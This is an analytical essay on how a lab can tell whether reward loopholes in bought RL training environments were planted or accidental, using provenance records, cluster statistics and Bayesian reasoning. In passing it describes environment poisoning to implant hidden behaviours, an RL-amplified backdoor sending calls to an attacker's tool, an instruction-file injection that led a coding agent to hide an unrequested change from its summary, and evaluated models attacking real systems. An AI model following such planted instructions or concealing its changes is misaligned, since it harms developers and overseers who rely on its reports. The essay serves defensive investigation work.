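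If the flaw is in the repository, the investigator needs to find out who wrote it, when, and who reviewed it. A tool such as git blame shows who last edited each line, but that person may only have changed the indentation, so the investigator has to find the change that introduced the behaviour. The author's name in the log can be forged, as David Miller's was in the 2003 attempt to put a backdoor in the Linux kernel, so it should be checked against the hosting service's login records, the review comments and the ticket that asked for the change. Approval of a long change within seconds suggests that nobody read it. If the history starts with a single bulk import because the vendor bought the code from another company, the investigator has to ask the seller the same questions.

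After the xz disclosure, people immediately examined the rest of Jia Tan's work. Delalande (2024), replying to Freund, asked for extra scrutiny of recent Linux kernel patches that involved Jia Tan. On a mailing list hosted by the security project Openwall (2024), another participant compared the sizes and time zones of Jia Tan's changes. Most of those stamped with a time zone used in China were small, as is usual in open source. Two recent ones had a different time zone, which made the participant suspect that serious work on the attack had begun around then. Authors control the clocks on their own computers, so this is only a lead.

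The same search works for the author of a suspicious grader, but it will also find accidental flaws. If a fifth of tasks have accidental loopholes, someone who wrote 30 tasks will have written about six with loopholes. The number of flaws is therefore weak evidence of intent, and a repeated odd construction is better evidence. If a language model wrote the grader, the investigator can give the same model the same prompt 100 times. If 30 of the results contain the flaw, it can be explained without sabotage. If none do, someone may have edited the code afterwards, or the recorded prompt may be incomplete.

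The date of the flaw also matters, because buyers presumably test a first delivery more carefully than its tenth update, which gives an attacker some reason to wait until after acceptance. The investigator should compare each later change with its description. In March 2024 Jia Tan replaced the files that held the attack code and explained that the new versions would be easier to reproduce. The investigator should ask about any change that does more than its description requires, although developers often bundle unrelated work, as Rajan found in the public training data.

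The last part of the check covers everything the supplier didn't write, including the base image, the exact version of every package, and the simulated applications in the workspace. A container image is a stack of layers, each with its own fingerprint, so an investigator can find the layer in which a file first appeared. Checking the grader alone isn't enough. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that, in robot control, a malicious simulator developer could implant a hidden behaviour by subtly altering the simulated world, even though the customer computed the rewards separately.

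| Finding | Common innocent cause | Who could be responsible if it was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered grader differs from the repository | Generated files, settings for one customer | Someone with access to packaging, or an intruder |
| Flaw is in the repository without review | Small team, deadline | The account's owner, or someone using the account |
| Flaw is in the repository with approval | Reviewer missed it | The author, perhaps with the reviewer or the company |
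| Flaw arrived in an update with a misleading description | Bundled changes | The author of the update |
| Flaw came from an outside package | Bug in that package | Its maintainer, or someone who broke into that project |
| Only the lab's copy has the flaw | The lab's own repair | Someone at the lab, or an intruder there |

### What signed build records prove

A supplier can automate part of this check. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for records of how software was produced. In its build track, a build platform separate from the developer's computer fetches the source at a named commit and builds the package. The platform then computes the package's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the package changes, and signs a statement linking the hash to the commit and the build instructions. The buyer recomputes the hash, checks the signature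 and compares the commit with the one it expected. At level 1 the record must exist, at level 2 a hosted platform must sign it, and at level 3 the platform must also prevent its users from forging it.

SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* makes the protection conditional on checking the package against expectations, so a signed record offers no protection if nobody at the lab verifies it. An investigator can still verify it later if the supplier kept the record.

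in-toto, an open framework whose statement format SLSA uses, can cover a longer chain of work. The project's owner lists the steps and who may carry out each one, and each participant signs a record of the files that went in and came out. For an environment, this could show that the grader in the container is the one the reviewer approved. It couldn't show that the reviewer understood it.

Build records would have made the xz attack harder. A build platform working only from the public repository would not have added the altered file, so Jia Tan would have had to put it there, where anyone could read it. The ordinary signature on the release gave no such protection. Liguori (2024) pointed out in the discussion after Freund's message that the attacker evidently had the signing key, and said he therefore wouldn't trust older packages from the same site either.

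Version 1.2 of SLSA added a source track, which addresses the missing record of 2003 more directly. Level 2 of the track requires a history of changes and their provenance, and level 3 requires technical controls that the project enforces continuously. Review by a second person matters most as a defense against a rogue contractor. SLSA cites the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap, where a contractor with repository access redirected funds to themselves, and suggests that a second reviewer could have caught the change.

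SLSA explicitly excludes, at every level, organisations that produce malicious software on purpose. It also doesn't cover code quality, and a package's level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies. Open source at least lets the public inspect a malicious producer's code, but SLSA offers no solution for closed source, which is how vendors sell most environments. Signed records can therefore help an investigator rule out an intruder or narrow a search to one employee's account, but they can't rule out deliberate poisoning by the company itself.

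### Records in the environment market

There is little public sign that environment suppliers keep such records or that labs ask for them. The people Barber and Denain interviewed cared mainly about reward hacking, difficulty and quality control, and the article doesn't mention signed builds or the history of a grader's code. Auriel W's published complaints about vendors are also about quality, including vendors who don't read rollouts or lack subject experts. Contracts are private, so some may require such records.

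Some open environments, including those on Prime Intellect's hub, are distributed as code packages instead of containers. They have no image layers to compare, so the investigator relies on package versions and the repository.

Tan and Singer (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, note that claims about where data and code came from are rarely bound cryptographically to the files they describe. They propose a gate that checks the evidence for such claims before anything enters training. They present a design and a plan for evaluating it, but no results. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists contaminated evaluation scripts among the supply-chain risks and recommends signed files, hashes and reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces the same package.

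SLSA suggests three ways for a customer to apply its levels to vendors: prefer those with credible evidence, write the requirement into the contract, or require certification by an outside auditor. The lower levels look affordable, given that simple website replicas cost around $20,000 and elaborate ones around $300,000, according to Barber and Denain. Until labs ask for signed records, a missing one will usually mean only that the supplier never made it.

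### When a dependency was the way in

A supplier can deliver a poisoned environment even if no one there did anything wrong. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes shared machine-learning tools as millions of lines of code by thousands of contributors, with accidental flaws and many opportunities to add deliberate ones. Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* (2026) reports that in the LiteLLM compromise, which led to the Mercor breach, an attacker appears to have uploaded the altered versions straight to the public package index, bypassing the project's usual release process. As with xz, this left a trace because the package no longer matched the source.

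LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that two malicious versions of the package were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. The project believes the attackers got in through a security scanner used in its release process. Customers running its official container weren't affected, because that container fixes every package version in advance. A supplier that built an environment in those 40 minutes without fixed versions could have picked up the malicious code, while the same recipe an hour later would have produced a clean image. The build time and the package versions in the image are therefore better evidence than the recipe.

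AI coding agents add another route. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a test in which a compromised package altered the file of project instructions that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, trusts. Codex then made a change that the developer hadn't asked for, with instructions to leave it out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised package, which is fair, since the attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. But the attack complicates attribution, because the change could reach the repository under the name of an employee who had asked for something else.

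This kind of tampering can leave an instruction file that changed without a recorded edit, an agent's summary that doesn't match the code, or code that does something that wasn't in the request. The investigator should therefore ask for the repository, the agent's session logs, and copies of its instruction files from the time. A supplier that follows NVIDIA's advice to fix exact package versions and monitor instruction files for unexpected changes will have better evidence to offer.

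A thief with a supplier's internal messages could also make a malicious change look routine by imitating the company's change requests, names and habits. Nolan reported that the samples Lapsus$ published after the Mercor breach appeared to include Slack data and ticketing information. Records that the supplier can't edit, such as the hosting service's own access logs, are therefore better evidence than the tickets.

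## Does a cluster of anomalies at one supplier point to intent?

When eight bad graders come from the same supplier, the cause is more often innocent than deliberate. The supplier may make the kind of task that goes wrong most, reuse a faulty part, or have had more of its work inspected than its competitors have. People may still suspect a plan, even if they would have put a single bad grader down to a mistake.

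### Eight anomalies instead of two

Suppose a lab trains on 1,000 environments, of which supplier A made 100. Twenty reward curves are anomalous, and 8 of them belong to A. (All these numbers are invented.) If anomalies struck environments at random, A would have about 2, and the chance of its having 8 or more would be

$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.0004$$

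or about 1 in 2,400. It is easy to misread this as the chance that A is innocent. It is the chance of such a cluster if every environment is equally likely to misbehave, and the audits described earlier found that some kinds of task are much easier to hack than others. A mostly makes terminal tasks, which are the kind with the most anomalies at this lab.

| Kind of task | Environments | Made by A | Anomalies | Expected for A |
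|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 200 | 80 | 16 | 6.4 |
| Everything else | 800 | 20 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 6.5 |

With an expected count of 6.5, the chance of 8 or more is about 0.3, so A's record is unremarkable.

One weakness of this correction is that the 16 terminal anomalies include A's own, so any sabotage by A would have raised the rate against which the lab judges it. Estimating the rate from the other suppliers is safer. If all 8 of A's anomalies are terminal tasks, the others had 8 in 120, which would give A about 5.4, so 8 is still not surprising. But if A had made 190 of the 200 terminal tasks, the other ten would be too few to show what is normal.

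Courts have faced the same problem with clusters of hospital deaths. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, examines cases where someone suspects a nurse or doctor because many patients died on their shifts. In one invented example, 10 suspicious deaths occur in the 15 shifts a nurse works and 6 in the 30 shifts the nurse doesn't. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the nurse has no effect, is 0.017. But 9 of the 16 deaths happened on morning shifts, and this nurse worked most of the mornings. Allowing for the time of day raises the p-value to 0.378.

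The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk spent years in prison partly because of a similarly uncorrected calculation. At her trial in 2003, a criminologist put the chance of so many deaths on her shifts at 1 in 342 million. Statisticians later argued that it may have been as high as 1 in 25, and a court acquitted her in 2010. She was a good nurse who quickly qualified for harder work, and at about that time the hospital began moving babies with genetic birth defects from intensive care to her ward. A supplier can come under suspicion in the same way if a lab sends it the hardest tasks because its work is good.

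The figure of 1 in 342 million was also the product of three p-values, one for each hospital where de Berk had worked. An investigator might make the same mistake by multiplying p-values across several deliveries from one supplier. Ten ordinary results with a p-value of 0.5 each multiply to about 0.001, so the product makes any long record look suspicious.

Chance also produces clusters when there are enough places for them to appear. Green and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 events fall at random over a year, there is a 93 per cent chance that some day has eight or more, although the chance for any particular day is below 1 per cent. Suppose the invented lab had 40 suppliers with 25 environments each. If the 20 anomalies fell at random, the chance that a given supplier had three or more would be about 1.3 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 40 did would be about 40 per cent.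 An investigator who noticed the supplier because of its cluster should use the larger figure.

### Shared parts and shared dates

All these calculations treat anomalies as independent events, but suppliers build many tasks from one template. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct solutions to 48 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps, repeated the last action that changed any data, and checked whether the grader rejected the result. The graders wrongly accepted six runs, including one that sent a colleague the same payment request twice. The six came from two of the 16 templates, and the graders accepted the repeated action in all three tasks from each. Adding one check per template that counted the new records caught all six.

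Abrich chose the edits after reading the graders, so the figures don't estimate how common such flaws are. A duplicate request also earns no more than a correct run, so it wouldn't make a reward curve climb. But the pattern shows why an investigator should count distinct flaws instead of environments. If A's 8 anomalies come from 3 templates and the other 12 from 12 different ones, there are 15 flaws and A has 3. If A also wrote about a tenth of the lab's templates, the chance that 3 or more of the 15 flaws would be A's is 0.18, even before adjusting for the kind of task.

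A shared component or recipe can spread one mistake even further. In the Avalon-M1 run, 60 of the 147 environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model. Zarov and colleagues attribute most of these leaks to what the environments sent back to the agent, such as feedback on a failed attempt, a tool result with its metadata attached, or an error message. They grouped the problems by mechanism, which put public environments from different builders together. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE had both left the fix in the repository's history, and 519 of 2,698 tasks in the MiMo coding set had it on another branch. Builders usually follow the same copy-and-reset recipe, as *Coding or Cheating?* notes, so even unconnected ones make this mistake. A flaw that other suppliers share is therefore poor evidence against A.

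Suppliers also deliver in batches, so the anomalies in one delivery may share a cause linked to that date. Green and colleagues describe an apparent rise in deaths on a neonatal ward in England that raised suspicion of deliberate harm. A medical statistician found the date when the rate rose, and a neonatologist recognised it as the day the hospital changed its supplier of milk formula. For a batch of environments, the investigator should look for a new version of a package or grading library, and for changes at the lab on the same date. The policy is also more capable when a batch is added late in a run, so it may find loopholes that it would have missed earlier.

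Some suppliers are careless, and their anomalies will cluster even after the investigator has allowed for all of this. An excess that remains after every correction shows that something about the supplier matters, but poor quality control is a much more common cause than sabotage.

### Four companies and one flawed test

A case from 2026 shows that seemingly separate incidents can trace back to one vendor. Irregular, a startup, tests AI companies' models for dangerous hacking skills before release. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had attacked real systems during such tests, and OpenAI and Meta described similar incidents at about the same time. In September, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google had confirmed the same for its Gemini model, which broke into three companies' systems in May. For weeks, it looked as if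 several companies had each lost control of a model.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. The model had to help a malicious employee of a fictional company reach a production database. The engineers thought they had invented the company's name, but it matched a real domain. They had also left internet access on by mistake. In a few runs, usually after hundreds of steps, models attacked the real site as if it were part of the exercise. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

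These were evaluations, so no model was being trained and there was no reward curve to examine. There is also no suggestion of sabotage. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all pointed to a misconfiguration. An investigator who treated the four disclosures as independent failures would see a striking cluster around one vendor, but if Irregular's account is right, there was only one failure. It would be easy to make a similar mistake with training environments.

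In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disputes that count because a shared root cause isn't the same as a single incident. Anthropic had described three incidents, including one in which a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software index, but Irregular's post examined only the one with the matching name. Woodward also found that the post gave three different explanations for the match: human oversight, a domain too obscure for Irregular's check to find, and the possibility that someone registers a matching domain after the test is built. A vendor has an interest in presenting many failures as one, so an investigator shouldn't accept a supplier's claim of "the same bug" without seeing the bug in each environment.

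Good records would resolve much of this uncertainty. A columnist for SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the test software version and network settings, so that a customer can later ask whether its runs used a faulty configuration. The equivalent for bought environments is a list of the template and grading library versions used in each delivery. With that list, the investigator can check whether A's anomalies all came from environments that used the same faulty version, and whether environments without it behave normally.

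### How suspicion changes the count

Suspicion also affects which events investigators count. In another invented example from Green and colleagues, deaths on a ward double from 100 to 200 a year for reasons unrelated to a newly hired nurse. Experts who don't know about the nurse would call 10 per cent of the deaths suspicious in both years, which gives 10 and then 20. If knowing about the nurse led them to call 5 per cent suspicious before the nurse arrived and 15 per cent afterwards, the counts would be 5 and 30. Suspicious deaths would then appear to rise sixfold instead of twofold, even though no one had been dishonest.

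The label "anomalous" also depends on someone's judgement of how much faster than its neighbours a curve must climb. In the supplier example, suppose reviewers who already suspect A drop three borderline curves from other companies and add three of A's, keeping the number of terminal tasks the same. A now has 11 of the 20 anomalies, and the chance of that many, corrected for terminal tasks, falls from 0.3 to about 0.02.

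Closer inspection has a larger effect. If a fifth of all environments have an accidental loophole and the lab searches all 100 of supplier A's, it will find about 20. Among the other 900, it will know only of the 12 that had already drawn attention, although an equally thorough search would find about 180. A fair comparison therefore requires searching every supplier's work, or at least a random sample of it, in the same way. Zarov's team ran its checks over all 147 environments every one to three days and examined the three best sessions from each, so its counts for different environments are comparable.

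Green and colleagues recommend blind classification. A case manager knows all the facts of the case and gives each expert only the information needed to answer that expert's question. A toxicologist, for example, tests the samples without knowing which patients the suspect could have reached.

In a lab, the case manager could mix flagged and unflagged environments from several suppliers and remove company names, authors and delivery dates. Before learning who made each environment, reviewers would record whether its curve is anomalous, whether the policy used a loophole, and whether the rewarded behaviour makes sense for the task. The blinding will be imperfect because suppliers have recognisable habits in how they lay out files and write code. Asking reviewers to guess the suppliers afterwards would show how well it worked.

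American forensic pathologists have objected to blinding because the circumstances of a death may be medically relevant. Reviewers could similarly argue that they need to know a supplier's conventions to read its code. They can have that information after they write down a first judgement. Otherwise, suspicion of the supplier is counted twice, once when the reviewer calls a loophole suspicious and again when the investigator considers who supplied it.

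The people guiding the investigation may also prefer a particular answer. Hospital administrators may find it easier to believe in one bad employee than to admit that their own staffing decisions led to deaths. The team that maintains a lab's training software has a similar reason to blame a supplier, while the team that chose the supplier has a reason to defend it. Green and colleagues recommend a panel of experts independent of both the suspect and the employer. A lab can at least choose reviewers who neither bought the environments nor built the training software.

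### Looking inside the supplier

Comparing suppliers can't show whether a faulty template or a malicious employee caused the anomalies, so the investigator has to split supplier A's environments, both anomalous and normal, in several ways.

| Where A's anomalies concentrate | Common innocent cause | What to compare next |
|---|---|---|
| One author | Inexperience, or a specialism in hard tasks | The author's tasks on other templates |
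| One template | A missing check copied into every task | Other authors' tasks on that template |
| One grading library | A bug in that version | Environments that use another version |
| One delivery date | A rushed batch, or a change at the lab | Other suppliers' environments from that week |

Suppose eight authors at A wrote ten terminal tasks each, and one of them wrote 5 of the 8 anomalous ones, when the average is 1. The probability that some author would have 5 or more by chance is about 1 per cent. But if this author wrote all ten tasks from a template that nobody else used, the investigator can't tell from these numbers whether the person or the template is responsible. The investigator needs to see the author's work on another project, or to ask a colleague to build a few tasks from the same template. This comparison also depends on reliable authorship records.

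Replacing the shared library with a corrected version is a more direct test. If A's environments then behave normally, the library explains the cluster, though someone may still have introduced the bug on purpose. An anomaly that remains doesn't prove that someone planted a second flaw as a backup, because agents may have found another way to cheat. When Zarov's team removed the fix from the repository histories, some agents began fetching it from the internet instead.

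The most informative comparison is between the graders' flaws and the behaviour those flaws reward. If all eight of A's graders leak the answer through one faulty feedback function, reused code explains the cluster. The cluster would be much harder to explain if the graders had different flaws and were written from different templates, yet all rewarded the policy for sending data to an outside address or for recommending one company's product. There is no obvious reason for unrelated mistakes to reward the same behaviour. Here too, the investigator should first rule out a judge model shared by all eight graders.

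However, investigators can easily read a purpose into a cluster after the fact. Eight patches that skip a security check could look like a campaign to make the model write insecure code, though policies skip such checks when nobody tests for them. One safeguard is to have blinded reviewers sort the rewarded behaviours from all suppliers into groups. If they group supplier A's behaviours together and can say what these have in common, the shared purpose is probably real. If they spread them among other suppliers' ordinary shortcuts, the investigator probably imagined it.

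### When a cluster carries weight

A cluster deserves more weight if it survives the comparison with similar tasks and also appears in data that did not prompt the suspicion. In the author example, the investigator could take 10 further tasks by the same person and 30 matched tasks by colleagues, and have blinded reviewers examine them all. If 6 of the 10 and 3 of the 30 contained a loophole of the suspected kind, the probability of a split at least that uneven would be about 0.003 if the author made no difference. The investigator would not need to correct for searching over many authors, because they had named this one beforehand. The result would show that the author matters, but not that the loopholes were deliberate, since a careless person also repeats mistakes.

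A cluster of anomalies is a reason to investigate, but other kinds of evidence do more to establish intent. In 1988 an American judge acquitted Jane Bolding, a nurse, because the statistics against her showed only that she had been present. Government epidemiologists had found that her patients were 47.5 times as likely to suffer a cardiac arrest as those of other nurses. In England, doctors noticed an unusual death rate among the patients of the physician Harold Shipman, but a first police inquiry in 1998 didn't find enough evidence to charge him. A court convicted him in 2000, after investigators found altered wills, falsified medical records and evidence of lethal doses of sedatives.

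Green and colleagues add that not finding supporting evidence where one would expect it may be strong evidence against misconduct. Deliberately poisoning eight environments should leave more traces than poisoning one, such as unexplained code changes or messages between the people involved. If A hands over complete records and they show no such traces for any of the eight, the cluster becomes less suspicious than it was at the start.

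A supplier without a cluster of anomalies may still have sabotaged an environment. A single environment can hold the 200 poisoned prompts that Guo and colleagues used. Suppose a supplier made 100 of the lab's non-terminal environments and sabotaged one. At the normal rate of 4 anomalies in 800, a supplier of that size would have at least one by accident about 39 per cent of the time, so a jump in the sabotaged environment's curve wouldn't stand out. A poison that doesn't change the curve wouldn't be counted. A careful attacker also has reason to work through a supplier whose products often fail by accident, or to spread the changes over several suppliers through a package they all use. An odd reward rule therefore needs the same careful reading whether it appears in a reputable supplier's only flagged environment or in one that belongs to a cluster.

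## How should the evidence be weighed together?

An investigator may end up with a cluster at one supplier, an odd reward rule and a gap in the records, each with its own innocent explanation. Bayes' rule shows what they amount to together. Let $D$ mean that someone planted the loophole, $A$ that it is an accident, and $E$ the evidence. In its odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid A)}$$

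The first fraction on the right is the prior odds and the second is the likelihood ratio. Odds of $o$ to 1 correspond to a probability of $o/(1+o)$. When findings are independent under each explanation, their likelihood ratios multiply.

### An invented case

Suppose a lab has traced an anomalous curve to a loophole and starts from prior odds of poisoning of 1 to 1,000, the middle estimate from the audits. The likelihood ratios in this example are invented. The supplier's anomalies still cluster after comparison with similar tasks, but careless suppliers produce such clusters nearly as often as malicious ones, so the ratio is only 1.2. The delivered grader differs from the one in the supplier's repository, which has a ratio of 50, and it rewards a feature unrelated to the task, which has a ratio of 20.

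| After counting | Odds of a planted loophole | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 0.001 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Cluster (1.2) | 0.0012 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Differing copy (50) | 0.06 to 1 | 6% |
| Irrelevant feature (20) | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |

The steepness of the curve isn't in the table because the prior already assumes that a loophole made the curve anomalous.

The last step is valid only if the findings are independent. Suppose the two copies differ in exactly the lines that reward the odd feature. One forgotten piece of debugging code would then explain both findings, and counting only the 50 leaves the probability at about 6 per cent. That is the cautious extreme, since a difference that consists of a strange reward rule is more suspicious than one that consists of generated files. The full rule replaces the second ratio with one that takes the first finding as known:

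$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid D)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid A)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid D)}{P(E_1 \mid A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, D)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, A)}$$

Suppose a differing copy accompanies 50 per cent of planted loopholes and 1 per cent of accidental ones, and an odd reward rule accompanies 60 per cent and 3 per cent, giving likelihood ratios of 50 and 20. If the two findings were independent, about 3 in 10,000 accidental loopholes would show both. But if a third of the accidental differences are leftover debugging code that also creates an odd rule, about 33 in 10,000 would. The combined ratio then falls from 1,000 to about 90, and the probability that the loophole was planted falls to about 10 per cent.

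The prior matters at least as much as any finding. With all three ratios at full value, prior odds of 1 to 10,000 give a probability of 11 per cent, and odds of 1 to 100 give 92 per cent. The prior also affects how often accusations are wrong. If a lab traces 1,000 anomalous curves to loopholes and the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, about one of the loopholes was planted. A reviewer who mistakes 1 per cent of the accidental loopholes for sabotage will make about ten false accusations and at most one correct one.

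One provenance finding can outweigh many statistical findings. Matching a single finding with a likelihood ratio of 50 would take more than 21 independent findings with a ratio of 1.2 each, and statistics about the same supplier are seldom independent.

The calculation should also include findings that point towards an accident. Suppose a planted loophole would leave a trace in the hosting service's logs 80 per cent of the time, and the complete logs contain none. The ratio is 0.2, which lowers the probability of deliberate poisoning from 55 to 19 per cent. If the supplier shows instead that its packaging script makes the same change for every customer, the investigator should remove the 50, because the finding no longer needs a special explanation.

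Even if the probability that the loophole was planted is 55 per cent, the supplier may not be the culprit. Suppose that the supplier or its staff account for two thirds of the prior for a planted loophole and intruders for one third. Staff can change the repository itself, so they leave a copy that differs from it only 30 per cent of the time, while intruders do so 90 per cent of the time. The weighted average is 50 per cent, as before. The posterior is then 45 per cent for an accident, 33 per cent for an intruder and 22 per cent for the supplier or its staff. A lab that blamed the supplier at this point would be wrong nearly four times in five.

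### What each finding is worth

The ratios below compare deliberate action of either kind with an accident. They are judgements based on the arguments in earlier sections, and nobody has measured them.

| Finding | Accidental loophole | Planted by supplier or staff | Compromised supplier | Ratio | Innocent explanation or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep curve, flat held-out scores | Expected | Possible | Possible | About 1 | A loophole that is easy to find |
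| Policy copies a leaked answer or writes hollow code | Expected | Possible | Possible | 0.5–1 | A file left over from setup |
| Cluster that survives stratification | Common at careless suppliers | Common | Possible | 1–2 | Poor quality control |
| Reward for an irrelevant feature | Rare | Expected if the aim is a hidden behaviour | Expected if the aim is a hidden behaviour | 5–50 | A judge model's quirk, or debugging code |
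| Same odd reward under unrelated graders | Very rare | Expected in a campaign | Expected in a campaign | 10–100 | A judge or template that the graders share |
| Change in the repository without review | Depends on the supplier's habits | Common | Common | 1–50 | Small team, deadline |
| Delivered grader differs from repository | Uncommon | Possible | Expected | 10–100 | Generated files, settings for one customer |
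| Malicious package in the image | Rare | Rare | Expected | 5–50 | Malware with another aim, such as stealing passwords |
| Complete, reviewed history | Expected | Common | Less common | 0.5–0.9 | A patient attacker can produce one, as with xz |

The table leaves out the possibility that the environment is sound but the model was poisoned before RL began. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned a model during supervised fine-tuning so that it would call an outside tool controlled by the attacker. The backdoor worked at most 0.2 per cent of the time at first. Ordinary RL, with unmodified data and rewards, raised that to between 40 and 98 per cent on inputs like those in training, because the tool returned correct answers and calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts. The tool's responses could also leave the model with lasting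 preferences for certain brands.

An investigator who sees a climbing curve, calls to an outside address and perhaps a preference for one company could easily blame the environment's supplier. To check whether the starting model is responsible instead, the investigator can train a different starting model in the same environment and see whether the original policy makes the same calls in other suppliers' environments. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats poisoned datasets and model checkpoints as a way to attack coding agents through their supply chain. Asking a language model to spot the problem doesn't help much yet. In Zhang's tests, such auditors had a precision of 4.5 per cent, so about 21 of every 22 alarms were false.

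### A precedent from disease outbreaks

Public health officials have a similar problem when they need to know whether someone released an unusual disease. Grunow and Finke (2002), in *A procedure for differentiating between the intentional release of biological warfare agents*, proposed a points system and applied it to an outbreak of tularaemia, a bacterial disease, in Kosovo in 1999 and 2000.

*A Systematic Review of Risk Analysis Tools* (Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre, 2017) describes a scoring tool for judging whether an outbreak was deliberate. Eleven of its criteria are suggestive, such as an unusual place, an unusual mode of transmission or unusually rapid spread. The investigator gives each one 0 to 3 points and multiplies the points by a fixed weight of 1, 2 or 3, for a maximum total of 54. A deliberate release is rated unlikely at up to 17 points, doubtful from 18 to 35, likely from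 36 to 50, and highly likely above 50. Two further criteria count as conclusive and are not included in the total: identifying the agent as a biological warfare agent and proving its release as a weapon.

A single suggestive criterion can contribute at most 9 points, so one striking finding can't lift an outbreak out of the lowest band. Bayes' rule has no such ceiling. Otherwise the two approaches are close relatives, because

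$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + \sum_i \log(\text{ratio}_i)$$

and adding points amounts to multiplying ratios if the points are proportional to the logarithms. The procedure has no separate term for the prior, although its criteria for the political and military situation do some of that work. It doesn't remove double counting either. The intensity of an epidemic and the speed of its spread are separate criteria, and one cause could easily raise both.

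The verdict for Kosovo was "doubtful", and direct investigation supported it. In *Tularemia Outbreak Investigation in Kosovo*, Reintjes, Dedushaj and colleagues (2002) compared 46 affected households with 76 unaffected ones and concluded that rodents were the source and that people caught the disease from contaminated food or water.

The procedure classified 8 of 13 past outbreaks correctly, including all five natural ones but only three of the eight unnatural ones. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that an outbreak is natural, since unnatural outbreaks were about 0.63 times as likely as natural ones to get one. A high score isn't conclusive either. No natural outbreak got one, but five cases are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 45 per cent. Chen and colleagues add that recognising natural outbreaks has little practical use, because health authorities assume an outbreak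 is natural anyway. *Converging and emerging threats to health security* makes the same point and says that agencies don't routinely use such tools.

One of the unnatural outbreaks was a salmonella epidemic in Oregon in 1984. The authorities first took it for ordinary food poisoning, and learned that a religious cult had caused it only when the cult's leader confessed a year later. According to the review, nobody would have recognised the attack without the confession. A lab could likewise mistake a poisoned environment for a bug and never learn that someone had poisoned it deliberately.

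Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2019), in *Recalibration of the Grunow–Finke Assessment Tool to Improve Performance*, revised the tool's criteria, weights and threshold, trying 238 versions on 11 outbreaks until one classified them all correctly. The share of unnatural outbreaks it caught rose from 38 to 100 per cent, but with that many attempts on so few cases, some of the improvement probably comes from fitting the tool to those particular outbreaks. The new version also classified two other outbreaks correctly, but a coin toss would do that one time in four.

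Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Using a grey relational analysis in an improved Grunow–Finke assessment tool*, dropped the fixed weights and scored each outbreak by its similarity to typical unnatural ones. Accuracy on 13 historical epidemics rose from about 55 to about 100 per cent. *Natural outbreaks and bioterrorism* warns that researchers set all such criteria and weights from past events, and advises against relying on them alone to decide where an ongoing outbreak came from.

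Experts have applied such a tool to the disputed origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. *Use of a risk assessment tool to determine the origin* (2024) gave the virus 41 of 60 points on a modified version, with high agreement between scorers. The Society for Risk Analysis' *New Study Reveals COVID-19 May Have Originated in a Lab* (2024) reports that the result favours an unnatural origin but can't prove one. *The harms of promoting the lab leak hypothesis for SARS-CoV-2 origins* (2024), a review by a large group of scientists, holds that most of the scientific evidence points to a natural origin. Whichever origin is correct, 41 of 60 points isn't a 68 per cent probability, and scorers who agree may share the same mistake.

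"Unnatural" also covers accidents. Kalyar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977*, found a high probability of an unnatural origin and mentioned an insufficiently weakened live vaccine as a candidate. *Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019* criticizes two-way tools for having no accidental scenario. It scores each explanation separately on 33 criteria, giving 12 points to a natural outbreak of a new disease and 17 to an accidental release. Its threshold for "highly probable" is 17, so changing one answer would have changed the label.

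A lab investigating an environment can borrow several practices from these tools. It can fix its criteria before looking at a case, keep conclusive findings apart from suggestive ones, and score each explanation separately. The tools' weights don't transfer to environments, and their record on known outbreaks is a reason not to trust any total score that hasn't been tested on new cases.

### Ratios that nobody has measured

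The obvious objection to the worked case is that it is falsely precise. Someone who wants a guilty verdict can choose 50 where a sceptic would choose 5, and the formula makes either choice look scientific.

The problem is easier to see with ranges in place of single numbers. Suppose the prior is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the cluster's ratio between 1 and 2, the differing copy's between 10 and 100, and the odd feature's between 5 and 50. The most lenient choice at every step gives a probability of 0.5 per cent, and the harshest gives 99 per cent. The figures are unlikely to all lie at the same extreme. If they vary independently, with each equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 80 per cent of results run from roughly 8 to 85 per cent. Reporting that range shows the lab that the evidence does not support a figure as precise as 55 per cent.

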